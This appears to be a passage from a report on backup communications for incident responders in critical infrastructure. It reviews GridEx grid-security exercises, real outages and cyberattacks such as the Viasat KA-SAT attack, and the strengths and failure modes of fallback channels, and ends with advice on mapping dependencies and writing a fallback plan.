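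These improvised channels worked best for a few people who already knew one another and had something simple to say. A technology chief can recognise a colleague's voice and describe an outage in two sentences. They worked much less well when Rogers had to summon a large team or notify outside organisations in the right order. They also took time to arrange, including five hours for a delivery of SIM cards. The damage at Rogers was lost service, but an intruder deleting backups could do a great deal of harm during a delay that long.

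The cases confirm the exercises' basic finding that responders often depend on the systems they have to repair. The evidence is strongest for companies that run networks, because their engineers use the company's own product to do their jobs. It is weaker for the more drastic conclusion of GridEx VI participants that losing communications would essentially halt grid restoration. Rogers and Facebook lacked a good fallback, but both recovered within about a day by sending people to the equipment. However, they had electricity, and a grid operator restarting after a wide blackout might not, so their recoveries do not disprove that conclusion.

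A handful of well-known cases also can't show how common the problem is, because regulators investigate disasters, and a company whose fallback worked at the first attempt has little reason to publish an account of it. There is even less evidence about compromise. The disclosures and advisories establish that intruders read responders' messages, but none of them describes a team that moved to an improvised channel and then confirmed that the intruder did not have access to it.

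## Why does the finding return after each exercise?

The finding may return because nobody has fixed the problem, or because organisers keep designing exercises that produce it. There is evidence for both explanations, and GridEx has enough of a public record to compare them.

*Nationwide Resilient Communications System (NRCS) Kickoff Meeting* (Wakefield, Sooter and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), includes E-ISAC's count that more than 60% of the recommendations from GridEx V, VI and VII concerned communication. That category is broad. The gaps E-ISAC lists include unclear roles in crisis plans and a need to share more kinds of information, which a backup channel would not fix. The share that concerns missing or fragile channels is presumably smaller.

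### Power and telephone companies need each other

Each industry needs the other to recover from a long blackout, and the order in which operators restore a grid makes this harder for the power companies. A working group of the industry's Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council divided restoration into four stages:

1. Control centres for the transmission lines hold a group call with the bodies that coordinate their region.
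2. Operators regain a view of the most important substations, to get a first picture of the grid.
3. They restart the grid from power stations that need no outside supply, which requires a constant link to individual plants.
4. While voltages are still unstable, they extend supply to the next most important customers. These can include waterworks, gas pipelines and the backbone of the commercial phone network.

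The phone companies may therefore have to wait until the fourth stage for grid power, but the power companies need to talk from the first stage. If the backup power at telephone sites runs out before the fourth stage, grid operators will need another way to communicate until then.

EPRI proposed a network of fixed stations that would not use commercial carriers and could run for weeks without outside power. It estimated that each station would cost $400,000 before installation and site work, so the equipment for a hundred would cost $40 million. A large utility might be able to afford one, but a station is useless until somebody else has one too. Two stations allow only one connection and ten allow 45, so the first buyer gets the least for its money. Wakefield and colleagues ended their presentation with an appeal for a "critical mass" of participants.

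It is also unclear who should pay. When NERC released the GridEx VI report in 2022, Brandon Wales of CISA told Utility Dive there were still questions about what support government could provide and what companies should handle themselves. He expected some of that work to happen before the next GridEx. After that exercise, one of the costliest recommendations was again for extra infrastructure, this time to carry voice and data between control centres. "These recommendations require resources, they require funding," E-ISAC's chief executive, Manny Cancel, told reporters, according to Daily Energy Insider.

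A NERC standard, COM-001-3, already covers alternative ways for grid operators to talk to one another, but Wakefield and colleagues caution that the common methods of complying may not be enough. If they're right, a utility could pass its audit and still have no working channel in a severe scenario. EPRI had an interest in making this point, since it was asking companies to pay $45,000 each to join the project. But its argument about the order of restoration would also apply to any network that someone else built.

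### What became of the recommendations

NERC's report on GridEx VI warned that finding simple, reliable alternatives was "not a trivial initiative". The record since then is uneven.

| Recommendation or project | Last step on public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wider participation in GridEx | Two new ways to take part, November 2025 | Completed |
| Working group's trial of backup equipment | Results presented in January 2025 | Completed, as a temporary trial |
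| Backup for the reliability coordinators' hotline | NERC planned improvements in spring 2024 | Cannot be established |
| Satellite phone directory for industry leaders | Recommendation to study platforms and costs, spring 2024 | Cannot be established |
| E-ISAC's review of resilient communications | First findings in January 2025, with the final report due in February | Cannot be established |
| EPRI's national network | Work on requirements started in January 2025 | No decision on construction at that date |

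In its trial, the working group connected three main sites by satellite links that did not pass through the satellite operators' ground stations, and the voice connection was reliable over long distances. The group also joined several kinds of satellite phone, mobile radio and ordinary telephone lines into the same conversation. Most of the satellite phones that utilities already own have no built-in conference calling, so they connect only two people at a time.

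High-frequency radio did less well. It connected individual sites and pairs of sites, but the radios' automatic calling system never connected all three main sites at once. Wakefield and colleagues say inadequate operator training contributed. The trial used equipment that anyone can buy, so the technology for much of what the GridEx participants wanted already exists. The larger obstacles are buying enough of it and teaching people to use it.

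The satellite phone directory should have been the easier job, but as Daily Energy Insider describes it, the recommendation was only for E-ISAC to evaluate platforms, processes and cost estimates for creating and maintaining one. E-ISAC could complete that evaluation without giving executives the numbers they need. NERC's plan for the hotline was firmer, since it intended to improve the backup in case the main facility was lost. NERC may have finished both jobs without announcing it, because details of an emergency hotline are useful to an attacker.

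By January 2025, E-ISAC's review had found that coordination processes across North America did not adequately reflect what people need to communicate in a major event. Familiarity with those processes varied widely, and so did the tools in use. This suggests that the industry had not settled on a common arrangement more than a year after GridEx VII, though it doesn't show that the hotline still lacked a backup.

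The national network comes closest to having stalled. More than three years after GridEx VI, EPRI was starting a nine-month project to decide what the network had to do. According to EPRI's notice, the project would produce a technical specification and a business plan for buying and maintaining the system. Under the schedule in the slides, the project would then pause for industry feedback. The organisers would choose between an industry-led network and applying for a federal grant, if the government offered another round. No money for construction was in place, although the pause was planned and so is not itself a sign of failure.

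E-ISAC has been quicker with changes it can make alone. By GridEx VIII, the past recommendations that organisers reported carrying out were about who took part. According to the American Public Power Association, they had added a tabletop scenario and a ready-made version of the exercise, GridEx-in-a-Box, in response to calls for more Canadian participation and easier access. E-ISAC designs the exercise, so it can make changes like these without asking hundreds of companies to buy compatible radios. It has acted on some recommendations, so general neglect is a poor explanation for the slow progress on shared channels.

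### How much of the finding comes from the script

Organisers began testing communications harder partly because an earlier exercise had tested them poorly. After GridEx IV, NERC recommended that future exercises address external communication, which some participants had been unable to practise effectively. Four years later, the organisers designed GridEx VI so that telephone companies could take part, and scripted a widespread loss of phone service. As would be expected, the GridEx VI report covered lost communications in more depth, so some of the apparent worsening comes from the harder testing.

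A loss scripted into an exercise is not evidence of how likely a real loss is. The GridEx VII scenario removed the main facility for the reliability coordinators' hotline, but the hotline's lack of a second route was real, and anyone with access could have checked it on an ordinary day. The gap in the satellite phone directory was also real and could have been checked the same way. These gaps are better evidence than the general statement, made in a discussion, that restoration would halt.

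A scenario can also grow more severe as fast as the industry improves. A utility that buys satellite phones has a fallback for an ordinary telephone outage. But EPRI's planners assume a "black sky" event, a disaster that disables power, water and telecommunications across a large region for much longer than a normal outage. They also assume that the ground stations and commercial carriers that many satellite phones depend on will be down. Under those assumptions, the utility is better prepared than before but still has a gap in its emergency communications.

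Cancel defended this kind of severity when NERC released the GridEx VI report. He said in README's *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked “shields up” approach to Russian threat* that the power industry's communications were "quite resilient", but the organisers wanted a scenario that tested assumptions about how the industry would operate. If everyone passes an exercise, it reveals little about where the arrangements would fail.

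The threat has changed too. Sledjeski and Bristow point out that most emergency communication plans were written for natural disasters or terrorist attacks, which usually strike at random and in one area, so neighbouring regions can lend people and equipment. State hackers may be able to keep access to infrastructure across several regions or a whole country, so the neighbours may need help at the same time. A region that prepared well for a hurricane could therefore fail in such an attack, even if its communications are no worse than before.

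Cancel's answer justifies severe scenarios as a way of finding limits, but it doesn't make results comparable between exercises. To measure progress, the organisers would have to repeat some conditions, or at least publish how much the players lost and what they could still do.

The way organisers collect results adds to the uncertainty. About a third of the participating organisations (82 of 252) answered the survey after GridEx VII. The organisers could not observe play inside the organisations, so they would not learn that a control room's backup radio didn't work unless someone told them.

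Responses from a third of the organisations are enough to provide useful examples, but not to establish how common a problem was. Suppose that 41 of the 82 respondents had reported trouble with a fallback channel. The true share could then be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 170 organisations had trouble, to 84%, if all of them did. The real figure would probably lie well inside that range, but it couldn't be worked out from the survey alone, because organisations with a bad experience may have been more or less willing to answer.

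### Players usually keep their phones and email

Exercises may also make a loss of communications look easier to manage than it is. README describes the participants in GridEx VI as "virtual attendees", so they discussed losing their networks while still connected by a working one. The executive tabletop two years later was held both in person in Washington and virtually.

Distributed play also depends on working tools. According to the SANS Institute's registration page for GridEx VIII, players use exercise tools to see the simulated conditions and respond by simulating the information they would share inside and outside their organisation. An employee can therefore get credit for warning a neighbouring utility without finding out whether the warning would have arrived.

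*PJM GridEx 2023 Lessons Learned* (Figuli and Sem, 2024) gives unusually specific figures on PJM's part in GridEx VII. The exercise used 70 injects, and people made more than 600 phone calls to or from PJM's simulator. The paper also lists the drill's SharePoint site, a shared website, among the things that worked well.

Those calls show roughly how much coordination the players needed. If each had lasted five minutes, 600 calls would have kept one satellite phone busy for 50 hours, longer than the two days of play. PJM would not have to route everything through one phone, and staff would probably make fewer and shorter calls in a real emergency. But handling a simulated blackout with hundreds of ordinary calls teaches a team little about which calls it could do without.

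PJM's players did get some relevant practice. Figuli and Sem say the black sky scenario let participants test policies they seldom use. Even when the phones still work in an exercise, people can learn a lot about who should call whom, and that knowledge would help them on any channel.

Organisers have good reasons not to switch off real communications. Players may need to report a genuine emergency during the exercise, and the people running it must be able to stop it. Power companies are similarly cautious about their equipment. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, says that few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. It describes Liberty Eclipse, a project funded by the US Department of Energy in which utilities defend an isolated power system on an island in New York while a team attacks it. Organisers could take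 away the players' usual phones in a setting like that without risking anyone's electricity supply.

The Department's communications drill makes people use their fallback channels, at much lower cost. But a call between two offices doesn't show that 20 organisations could coordinate a restoration over the same equipment.

Scripting a loss of communications can make such a failure seem more likely than it is, while leaving phones and email working during the exercise can make it seem less disruptive. These biases don't simply cancel out, because an exercise might lead people to overestimate how often they will need a fallback and still underestimate how badly they will cope when they do.

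### What repetition can prove

Repeated findings are weak evidence of a lack of progress because even an improved industry couldn't expect a clean report from GridEx. Suppose, for illustration, that an exercise would produce a communications recommendation 95% of the time if the industry had made real progress and every time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would put the probability of no progress at only about 54% after three exercises that all produced the recommendation. Even that small increase assumes the exercises are independent, although the same organisation runs them all.

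A recurring recommendation does show that the participants and organisers still consider the matter unfinished. E-ISAC's review and EPRI's project would be hard to explain if the two organisations thought existing backups were adequate for the worst cases. The real outages show that communications also fail outside exercises.

More specific findings would make progress easier to judge. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC is planning improvements for GridEx IX in 2027. If participants in that exercise still had no shared list of satellite phone numbers, four years after GridEx VII, that would be good evidence that the industry had failed to act on a recommendation that was fairly easy to carry out. Another general call for resilient communications could mean either that the industry had failed to act or that the organisers had written a harder scenario.

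## Which fallback channels exist, and how does each fail?

Fallback channels range from satellite phones and private cables to a person carrying a written note. Each relies on something ordinary communications also use, such as a telephone exchange, a cloud provider or a road.

### Satellite phones

A satellite phone sends its signal to a satellite instead of a nearby mast, so it can work where an attack or a storm has disabled the local network. Globalstar's satellites send the call straight back down, so a Globalstar ground station must be in view of the same satellite. Iridium's satellites can pass a call to one another and bring it down somewhere else. A call to an office or mobile number still has to reach it through the ordinary phone network, and fails if that network is down.

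The freight company's analyst could therefore have a working satellite phone and still be unable to reach a manager's mobile. A call between two satellite phones avoids that problem, but it usually still needs the operator's ground equipment to set it up.

Satellite phones are also awkward to use indoors. Wakefield and colleagues report that in the power industry's trial of backup equipment, terminals using low-orbit satellites needed an open view towards the horizon in every direction. These satellites cross the sky within minutes, so a wall on one side can cut off a call that began well. Unless the organisation has already fitted a roof antenna, the user has to stand outside, away from the control room's screens and documents.

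Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, so a fixed dish can keep pointing at them. They orbit about 35,800 km up, so a signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel there and back. That delay is within the half-second limit Wakefield and colleagues prefer for emergency voice links, but it is long enough for people to start talking over one another.

A handset usually carries one call at a time, so telling 20 people the same thing in three-minute calls takes an hour. People can learn to use one quickly, but someone has to keep it charged, pay the subscription and make test calls.

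Satellite calls are not necessarily private either. In 2012, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum worked out the encryption in two satellite phone standards and found serious weaknesses in both. Someone with the right receiver may be able to listen in without access to the phone or the operator's network.

### Satellite internet and the attack on Viasat

A satellite internet dish can connect a whole office to email, video meetings and shared files. It avoids the local cables and masts, but staff still depend on cloud services and logins. If the freight company put a dish on its roof, the intruder who controls its login system could still read the company chat.

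The satellite network can also be the target. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers hit KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the US company Viasat. A subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat ran the affected part. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two simultaneous lines of attack.

Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, several modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Staff forced the offending modems off the network, but others took their place over the next several hours.

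The attackers had also used a badly configured VPN device, which lets people connect to a private network from outside, to get into the part of the network that engineers used to manage it. From there they could send modems the same commands the engineers could. They ordered many modems to overwrite key data in their own memory, which left them unable to rejoin the network. Tens of thousands dropped off, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine.

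Viasat found no sign that the attackers had damaged the satellite. Customers that Viasat managed directly, including governments, kept their service from the same satellite. Who lost service therefore depended more on the management system than on the satellite. A Ukrainian office with two KA-SAT dishes could have lost both to the same command.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but repairing the modems took much longer. Viasat could fix some over the air, and a factory reset would restore the rest, but the company judged that replacing them was often quicker. By the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors. The attack also cut off remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, far from the fighting.

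According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre, officials said the attack was meant to disrupt satellite communications in Ukraine. It is less clear how much it harmed the country's defence. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later said the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and had satellite links as a backup. If so, the attackers disabled a fallback while the primary channel still worked. The loss would have mattered far more if they had also cut the landlines.

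Satellite networks can also fail without an attack. In July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's internal software took down Starlink, its low-orbit internet service, for about two and a half hours worldwide. A company with dishes in ten countries would have lost service in all ten.

Some satellite links are easy to overhear. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland reported in 2025 that they had picked up unencrypted calls, text messages and company data from geostationary satellites with about $800 of equipment. Encrypting messages before they reach the dish solves much of this problem, but it doesn't restore service when a modem can no longer connect.

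### High-frequency radio

High-frequency (HF) radio needs no satellite, mast or cable between sender and receiver. The transmitter sends a signal upwards at 3 to 30 megahertz, and an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere bends it back to the ground hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Each end needs a radio, a large antenna, power and a trained operator.

The charged layer changes between day and night and with the sun's activity, so a frequency that works at noon may not work at midnight. Modern radios can search for a usable frequency automatically, but in the power industry's trial this feature never connected all three main sites.

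Few organisations could cover a continent with their own radio stations, but members of the US SHARES programme can use one another's. According to CISA's *SHARES FAQs*, a member looks up the right station and frequency in a handbook and sends the message. If the addressee is out of range, other stations relay the message until one can deliver it. Members do not have to ask anyone to activate the system first.

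SHARES has more than 1,350 stations, which belong to 104 organisations, and nearly 500 registered emergency personnel, or about one person for every three stations. Organisations may also let other qualified staff operate their radios, so the total number of operators could be higher. Still, the ratio suggests that skilled people could run short before radios do. Members can use about 200 channels, according to the Minnesota Department of Health.

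CISA holds practice sessions every Wednesday, mostly around midday to fit members' working hours. These sessions keep operators in practice but are a poor test of whether the same stations could reach one another at three in the morning. Members can use the channels for their own tests at other times.

HF radio works well for short written messages but poorly for large files. At an assumed 5,000 bits a second, a 2,000-character message takes about three seconds and a one-megabyte document takes about 27 minutes. A poor signal would slow both.

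Anyone within a very large area can listen, unless the stations encrypt what they send. CISA makes members sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see the lists of channels and stations. This makes eavesdropping harder, but anyone can still find an active channel by tuning through the band.

HF stations can also depend on cables. Ice damaged a SHARES antenna belonging to the National Communications System, the federal body then in charge of the programme. After workers replaced the antenna, the agency still needed new circuits between its operations centre and the tower to regain full remote control, according to its *NCS Installs New SHARES Antenna to Enhance High Frequency Emergency Radio*. If such a circuit fails, someone has to drive to the tower. Solar flares can disrupt HF radio across a wide area, as they did repeatedly in the Caribbean in September 2017 while emergency teams were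 dealing with Hurricane Irma.

### Local radio and public-safety networks

Police officers, firefighters and utility crews use two-way radios that work over much shorter distances. One handset can reach another directly or through a repeater, a station on a roof or hill that receives the signal and sends out a stronger copy. Repeaters need power, and some systems also need cables or microwave links between repeaters.

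First responders' radios of this kind remained reliable in Nashville when landlines, mobile phones and data connections failed after a bombing on 25 December 2020. The bomb, in a parked vehicle, exploded outside a building that housed much of the region's telephone and internet equipment. According to CISA's *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022), the explosion disrupted about 170 emergency call centres, some as far away as Kentucky and Alabama.

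FirstNet, a mobile network that AT&T runs for US emergency services, did less well. The bomb left the network's equipment undamaged but broke two water mains, which flooded the backup generators. According to the federal body that oversees the network, quoted in Urgent Communications' *FirstNet Authority releases new details about impact of Nashville explosion*, the batteries ran out before engineers could reroute all the services. AT&T brought in mobile masts that connect by satellite, and local service returned within four hours.

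A mobile mast can take longer to arrive than a cell site's batteries last. The FirstNet Authority gives AT&T up to 14 hours after a valid request to put a mobile mast on the air. The *Emergency Response Services Customer Guide* from UScellular, another carrier, sets a minimum of four hours' battery power for the company's masts. A site with four hours of battery and no generator would be off the air for ten hours if a replacement was requested when the power failed and took the full 14 hours.

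A mistake can also take the network down nationwide. On 22 February 2024, AT&T used an incorrect procedure while expanding its network and triggered protective mechanisms that kept users off. Wassel's *FirstNet Authority Update on Network Outage Task Force* reports that FirstNet users could not connect between 3:45 and 6:00 a.m. Eastern time. The Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, a summary of the federal regulator's investigation, adds that AT&T did not notify them until three hours after the outage began, when their service was already back. AT&T's ordinary customers waited at least 12 hours for a full recovery, so FirstNet's priority did help. A health service in Fort Worth, Texas, reportedly lost contact with its field staff and returned to dispatching them by radio.

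A basic radio channel carries one speaker at a time. If 20 organisations each need two minutes to report, one round takes 40 minutes, and anyone with an urgent message has to interrupt it. Users need some practice at keeping messages short, and someone has to maintain the batteries, antennas and channel settings.

Hobbyists with scanners can follow unencrypted radio traffic. Strong encryption helps, but some radio encryption is weak. In 2023, researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue disclosed that an ordinary laptop could take about a minute to break one of the encryption methods in TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces and utilities outside the US use.

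### Priority calling

In a disaster, calls often fail because too many people use the phone network at once. The director of the US priority calling service for landlines says in eWeek's *Can You Hear Me When It Counts?* that engineers build the network to complete 99% of calls in the busiest hour of the year. In a national emergency, the completion rate can fall to 10%. If attempts were independent, a caller would then need seven of them for a better-than-even chance of getting through.

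Priority calling moves selected callers up the queue. In the US, CISA runs two free services for people with emergency duties. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers landlines, and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers mobiles.

A GETS user dials an access number, enters a PIN from a card, then dials the number they want. The network can route the call around a blockage, try a second or third long-distance carrier, or hold it in a queue for up to 30 seconds. A WPS user dials *272 before the number. If every nearby radio channel is busy, the call waits up to 28 seconds for the next free one. These details come from *Emergency Communications* (2009), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, a priority call does not cut off calls in progress.

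The services have a good record on damaged and crowded networks. In the week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, users attempted more than 19,000 GETS calls and completed 95% of them. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they completed 95% of GETS calls and 89% of WPS calls. Most of the calls that failed during Katrina, and during Hurricane Rita the following month, failed because of storm-damaged equipment rather than congestion.

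Priority calling therefore helps when a network is congested but not when it is down. CISA's *WPS Fact Sheet* (2019) claims a better chance of completing a call only on an "operational cellular network", and Verizon's *Wireless Priority Service* (2023) does not guarantee that a call will connect. A similar service would not have helped when the core of Rogers's network crashed in 2022, even though many phones still showed a signal. The completion rates may also overstate how well the services work, because the network may not record a failed call from a phone with no signal.

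CISA's guidance has varied on when a GETS call from a mobile phone gets priority. CISA (2023) says it gets none until it reaches a landline network. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Overview* (2024), it gets some priority on mobile networks that support WPS. Callers can improve their chances of getting through by using GETS and WPS together, and CISA has an app that does this.

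GETS had more than 227,000 subscribers in April 2009, according to GAO, and WPS had more than 155,000 users by 2019, according to CISA. Because priority helps each user less as more people have it, carriers can rank WPS users in five categories during extreme congestion, with senior leaders and policymakers at the top and disaster recovery staff at the bottom.

CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes some less obvious limits. WPS does not work on prepaid phones, so a company can't enrol any it keeps for emergencies. When an employee changes carrier, someone has to request a transfer of WPS. For international calls, GETS gives priority only on the US part of the route, which could matter when companies and governments in several countries have to act together.

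An intruder in a phone company's network can intercept a priority call as easily as any other. The person who answers sees no sign that the call has priority, so priority status doesn't help prove who is calling.

### Messaging on separate accounts and devices

The freight company's analyst had a phone signal and internet access that night, but she needed a channel that the intruder could not open with the stolen login. A separate messaging system provides one by giving each responder a new account not linked to the company login, preferably on a second phone.

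A messaging app sends messages over the mobile network or Wi-Fi to the provider's servers, which pass them on to the recipients. With end-to-end encryption, the provider cannot read them. A group can include hundreds of people and exchange documents and log files, which is hard to do over any kind of radio. Most people already know how to use such an app, so most of the work is charging and updating the phones, adding new employees and removing those who leave.

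A second phone is not independent if the company manages it through the same system as its laptops, because an intruder with administrator rights to that system might be able to wipe the phone or install software on it. It may also use the same carrier as the first phone. After the Nashville bombing, ASPR TRACIE, a US health department service that collects lessons on emergencies, passed on advice from the region's hospitals to use several mobile and internet providers and to consider phones with two SIM cards. Some hospitals there had kept staff connected with backup phones and mobile hotspots from a second provider.

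Having two SIM cards does not help when a messaging service's own servers fail. The disruption to Signal during the AWS outage of October 2025 would have affected a phone on any carrier.

Encryption also does not protect a group from its own members. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed upcoming air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic. The encryption worked, but the editor received the plans because he was in the group. Russian hackers have gained similar access by tricking Signal users into scanning a code that links the users' accounts to the hackers' device, which then receives their new messages too.

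### Dedicated private lines

A dedicated line connects two fixed places and carries only its owner's or tenant's traffic, so a surge in public calls does not slow it down. It can carry voice, video and data at high speed. In HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*, Brian Harrell, a former US homeland security official who helped develop GridEx, suggests private fibre-optic networks for essential grid communications. He also suggests cloud-based systems, but these could bring back dependencies like those the AWS outage exposed.

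A rented private line may not be fully separate from the public network, because it can run through the same trench, bridge or exchange building. In Nashville, AT&T sent outage notices to emergency call centres, but some centres never received them because the explosion had damaged the links. Renting a second line for safety therefore means checking where both cables run, and continuing to check, because the phone company may later move one.

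A communications line can fail even when it has a backup. On 28 April 2025, air traffic controllers in Philadelphia who guide planes into Newark airport lost radar and radio contact for up to 90 seconds. The US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the main communications line had gone down and the backup had not taken over. People would hardly have had time to notice the problem and switch by hand.

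A private line also reaches only the places at its ends. It can connect two control rooms around the clock, but it would not have helped the freight company's analyst wake an executive at home. The owner needs network engineers to maintain it. An outsider generally needs access to the cable or to the equipment at either end to listen in, and a company that rents out the line has both. Encryption between the two ends protects what people say, but someone with that access could still disable the line.

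### Couriers and meeting in person

A courier needs no phone network and can carry a great deal of information. At an average of 80 km/h, a 300 km journey takes three and three-quarter hours. If the courier carries a one-terabyte drive, the transfer rate is nearly 600 megabits a second, faster than many office internet connections. But if the recipient sends a question back by courier, the answer takes another seven and a half hours to arrive, so couriers suit evidence, encryption keys and written orders better than discussion.

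Meeting in person is better for a discussion. People who know one another don't need a password to prove who they are, and they can settle in minutes what would take dozens of radio messages. But only people who can reach the room and fit in it can take part. After the attacks of September 2001, the US closed its airspace to civilian flights for about two days, so a plan to fly everyone to one city would have failed.

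Nashville officials fell back on travel, suggesting that people who could not get through to 911 go to the nearest police or fire station. The phone company's technicians were ready to restore backup power, but they could not enter the damaged building because it was a crime scene. Facebook's engineers also found in 2021 that getting to the building was not enough.

Couriers need little training, but they need fuel, passable roads and permission to enter. The main upkeep is updating the meeting place and the list of people. An adversary can also follow a courier. Osama bin Laden avoided phones and the internet and relied on couriers, but the CIA found his house in Pakistan partly by tracking one of them. At a meeting, a compromised phone can record everyone in the room.

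### How much a second channel helps

Suppose the freight company keeps two fallbacks, a messaging app and a conference-calling service, and each fails in 5% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 400 (0.05 × 0.05).

Suppose that a fifth of each channel's failures come from a common cause, such as an outage at the cloud provider that hosts both. The common cause stops both channels in 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of emergencies. Each channel also fails independently in another 4% of emergencies, and these failures coincide in 0.04², or 0.16%. The company therefore loses both channels in about 1.2% of emergencies, or one in 86. Once one channel has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 23%, not 5%.

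Most of that risk comes from the cloud provider, so making each product more reliable does little. If the company halved the failures that are particular to each channel, it would still lose both in about 1.0% of emergencies. If it instead added a third, equally reliable service on the same cloud, it would lose all three in about 1.0%. An HF radio can be a better third channel even if it is much less reliable than that service. If the radio failed in 20% of emergencies, independently of the other two channels, the company would lose all three in only 0.23%.

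Fully independent fallback channels are hard to find. Wakefield and colleagues list severe space weather among the disasters that could cause a very long blackout, and the same solar storm could also disturb satellites and HF radio.

The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance, so it underestimates the risk when an attacker picks the targets. An intruder who has studied the freight company would look for the shared cloud provider or the administrator who manages both services. Suppose one emergency in ten is such an attack, and the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling the shared part. Those attacks alone would stop both channels in 5% of all emergencies. Accidental failures in the other nine-tenths would bring the total to about 6%, five times the earlier figure.

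An attacker can also hit two channels that have nothing in common except their owner. Independent equipment still helps, because the attacker must find two ways in and use both at the right time. But the attacker can choose that time, and KA-SAT went down on the morning Ukraine was most likely to need a spare channel. The 6% also covers only loss of the channels. If an intruder leaves both channels working and reads the messages, the company may record no failure.

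The table compares the channels. Its entries on capacity assume a typical set-up, and encryption or extra equipment can change some of them.

| Channel | How people lose it | How an adversary compromises it | Capacity | Shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite phone | Blocked view of the sky, flat battery, failed ground station | Receives the signal and breaks weak encryption | One call per handset | Operator's ground stations; the phone network for calls to ordinary numbers |
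| Satellite internet | Disabled modems, failed network software | Intercepts unencrypted links, or enters the management network | A whole office | Operator's management system, cloud services, logins |
| HF radio | Solar activity, damaged antenna, no trained operator | Listens from far away or transmits false messages | One conversation or slow data link per channel | Power; sometimes a cable to the antenna |
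| Local two-way radio | Repeater loses power, or users are out of range | Listens with a scanner or breaks weak encryption | One speaker at a time per channel | Power, repeater sites, links between them |
| Public-safety mobile network | Configuration error, exhausted batteries | Enters the carrier's network | Many users over a wide area | Commercial carrier, fibre, power |
| Priority calling | Damaged or dead phone network | Intercepts it like an ordinary call | Hundreds of thousands of subscribers, who compete in a crisis | The public phone network |
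| Messaging on separate accounts and devices | Cloud or mobile outage | Takes over a phone, links a device or joins the group | Hundreds of people, with files | Cloud provider, mobile carrier, sometimes device management |
| Dedicated private line | Cut cable, or a backup that does not take over | Taps the cable or controls equipment at one end | High, but only between fixed sites | Trenches, exchange buildings, power |
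| Courier | Blocked road, closed building | Follows, bribes or searches the courier | Large files, with hours between question and answer | Roads, fuel, access to buildings |
| Meeting in person | People cannot travel or enter | Plants a microphone or compromises a phone in the room | One room | Transport, a safe meeting place |

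## How is a fallback plan written, tested and judged?

It is easier to start a fallback plan with the conversations people must have in the first hours of an incident, then choose the equipment. A company that buys satellite phones first has to guess whom they should connect.

### List the conversations, then trace the channels

The freight company could list four conversations for the night its analyst found the intruder. The analyst and the head of security must decide whether to disable the stolen administrator account. The head of security and the chief executive must decide whether to shut down the login system. Someone must ask the login system's supplier for help. The depot managers need to know whether the lorries will leave in the morning.

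For each conversation, the plan should list the participants, their deputies, the deadline and the harm an eavesdropper could do. The analyst needs a private channel within minutes. The message to the depots is only a sentence long and can wait until 5 a.m., but it has to reach every depot. The plan can use separate channels for the two.

Outside suppliers belong on the list too. *CI Fortify* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, and its partners on disconnecting vital industrial systems from other networks. It warns that many operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel and incident responders in a crisis, and recommends arranging emergency communications with staff and any essential outside companies beforehand.

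The next step is to write down what each channel depends on. For the freight company, the result might look like this.

| Channel | Power | Carrier | Login | Device | Contact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat | Office and data centre | Office internet provider | Company login | Company laptop | Staff directory behind the company login |
| Second chat product | Office and another data centre | Office internet provider | Company login | Company laptop | Staff directory behind the company login |
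| Personal mobiles | Phone battery, mast | Mobile carrier A | None | Personal phone | Printed list |
| Separate messaging accounts | Phone battery, mast, provider's data centre | Mobile carrier B | Separate accounts | Second phone | Printed list |
| Satellite phones | Phone battery, ground station | Satellite operator | None | Handset at each site | Printed list |

Any entry that appears twice in a column may be a shared dependency, such as the login that the two chat products share. The three fallbacks have separate carriers and devices, but all use the printed list. If nobody has updated it for two years, all three could fail together.

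The Australian Signals Directorate names some dependencies that are harder to see, including shared directories, clocks and the certificate services that computers use to check that they are connecting to the right machine. An encrypted phone system may fail to connect a call if it cannot reach these services. The agency also wants to keep backup generators for vital systems out of the control of less trusted networks, since an intruder in the office network might otherwise switch them off. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, adds recovery procedures that need a licensing server, without which a team could be unable to start a clean copy of its software.

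The freight company should include only channels it can use. According to the Department of Energy, that means having the equipment, emergency power, instructions and trained people as well as the device itself. A satellite phone with a lapsed subscription should stay out of the plan until the subscription is renewed. The final plan might be short, with separate messaging accounts for the incident team, mobiles for the depots, and satellite phones at headquarters and the largest depot.

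### Decide in advance who can order a switch

An intruder who only reads the chat causes no breakdown, so the plan needs other triggers for switching to the fallback and must specify who may act on them.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends defining in advance what triggers each stage of disconnection. In its example, a fictional electricity transmission company disconnects in five stages. It first blocks remote workers from its industrial systems, then remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links between its office and industrial networks, then the less important links to other grid companies, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

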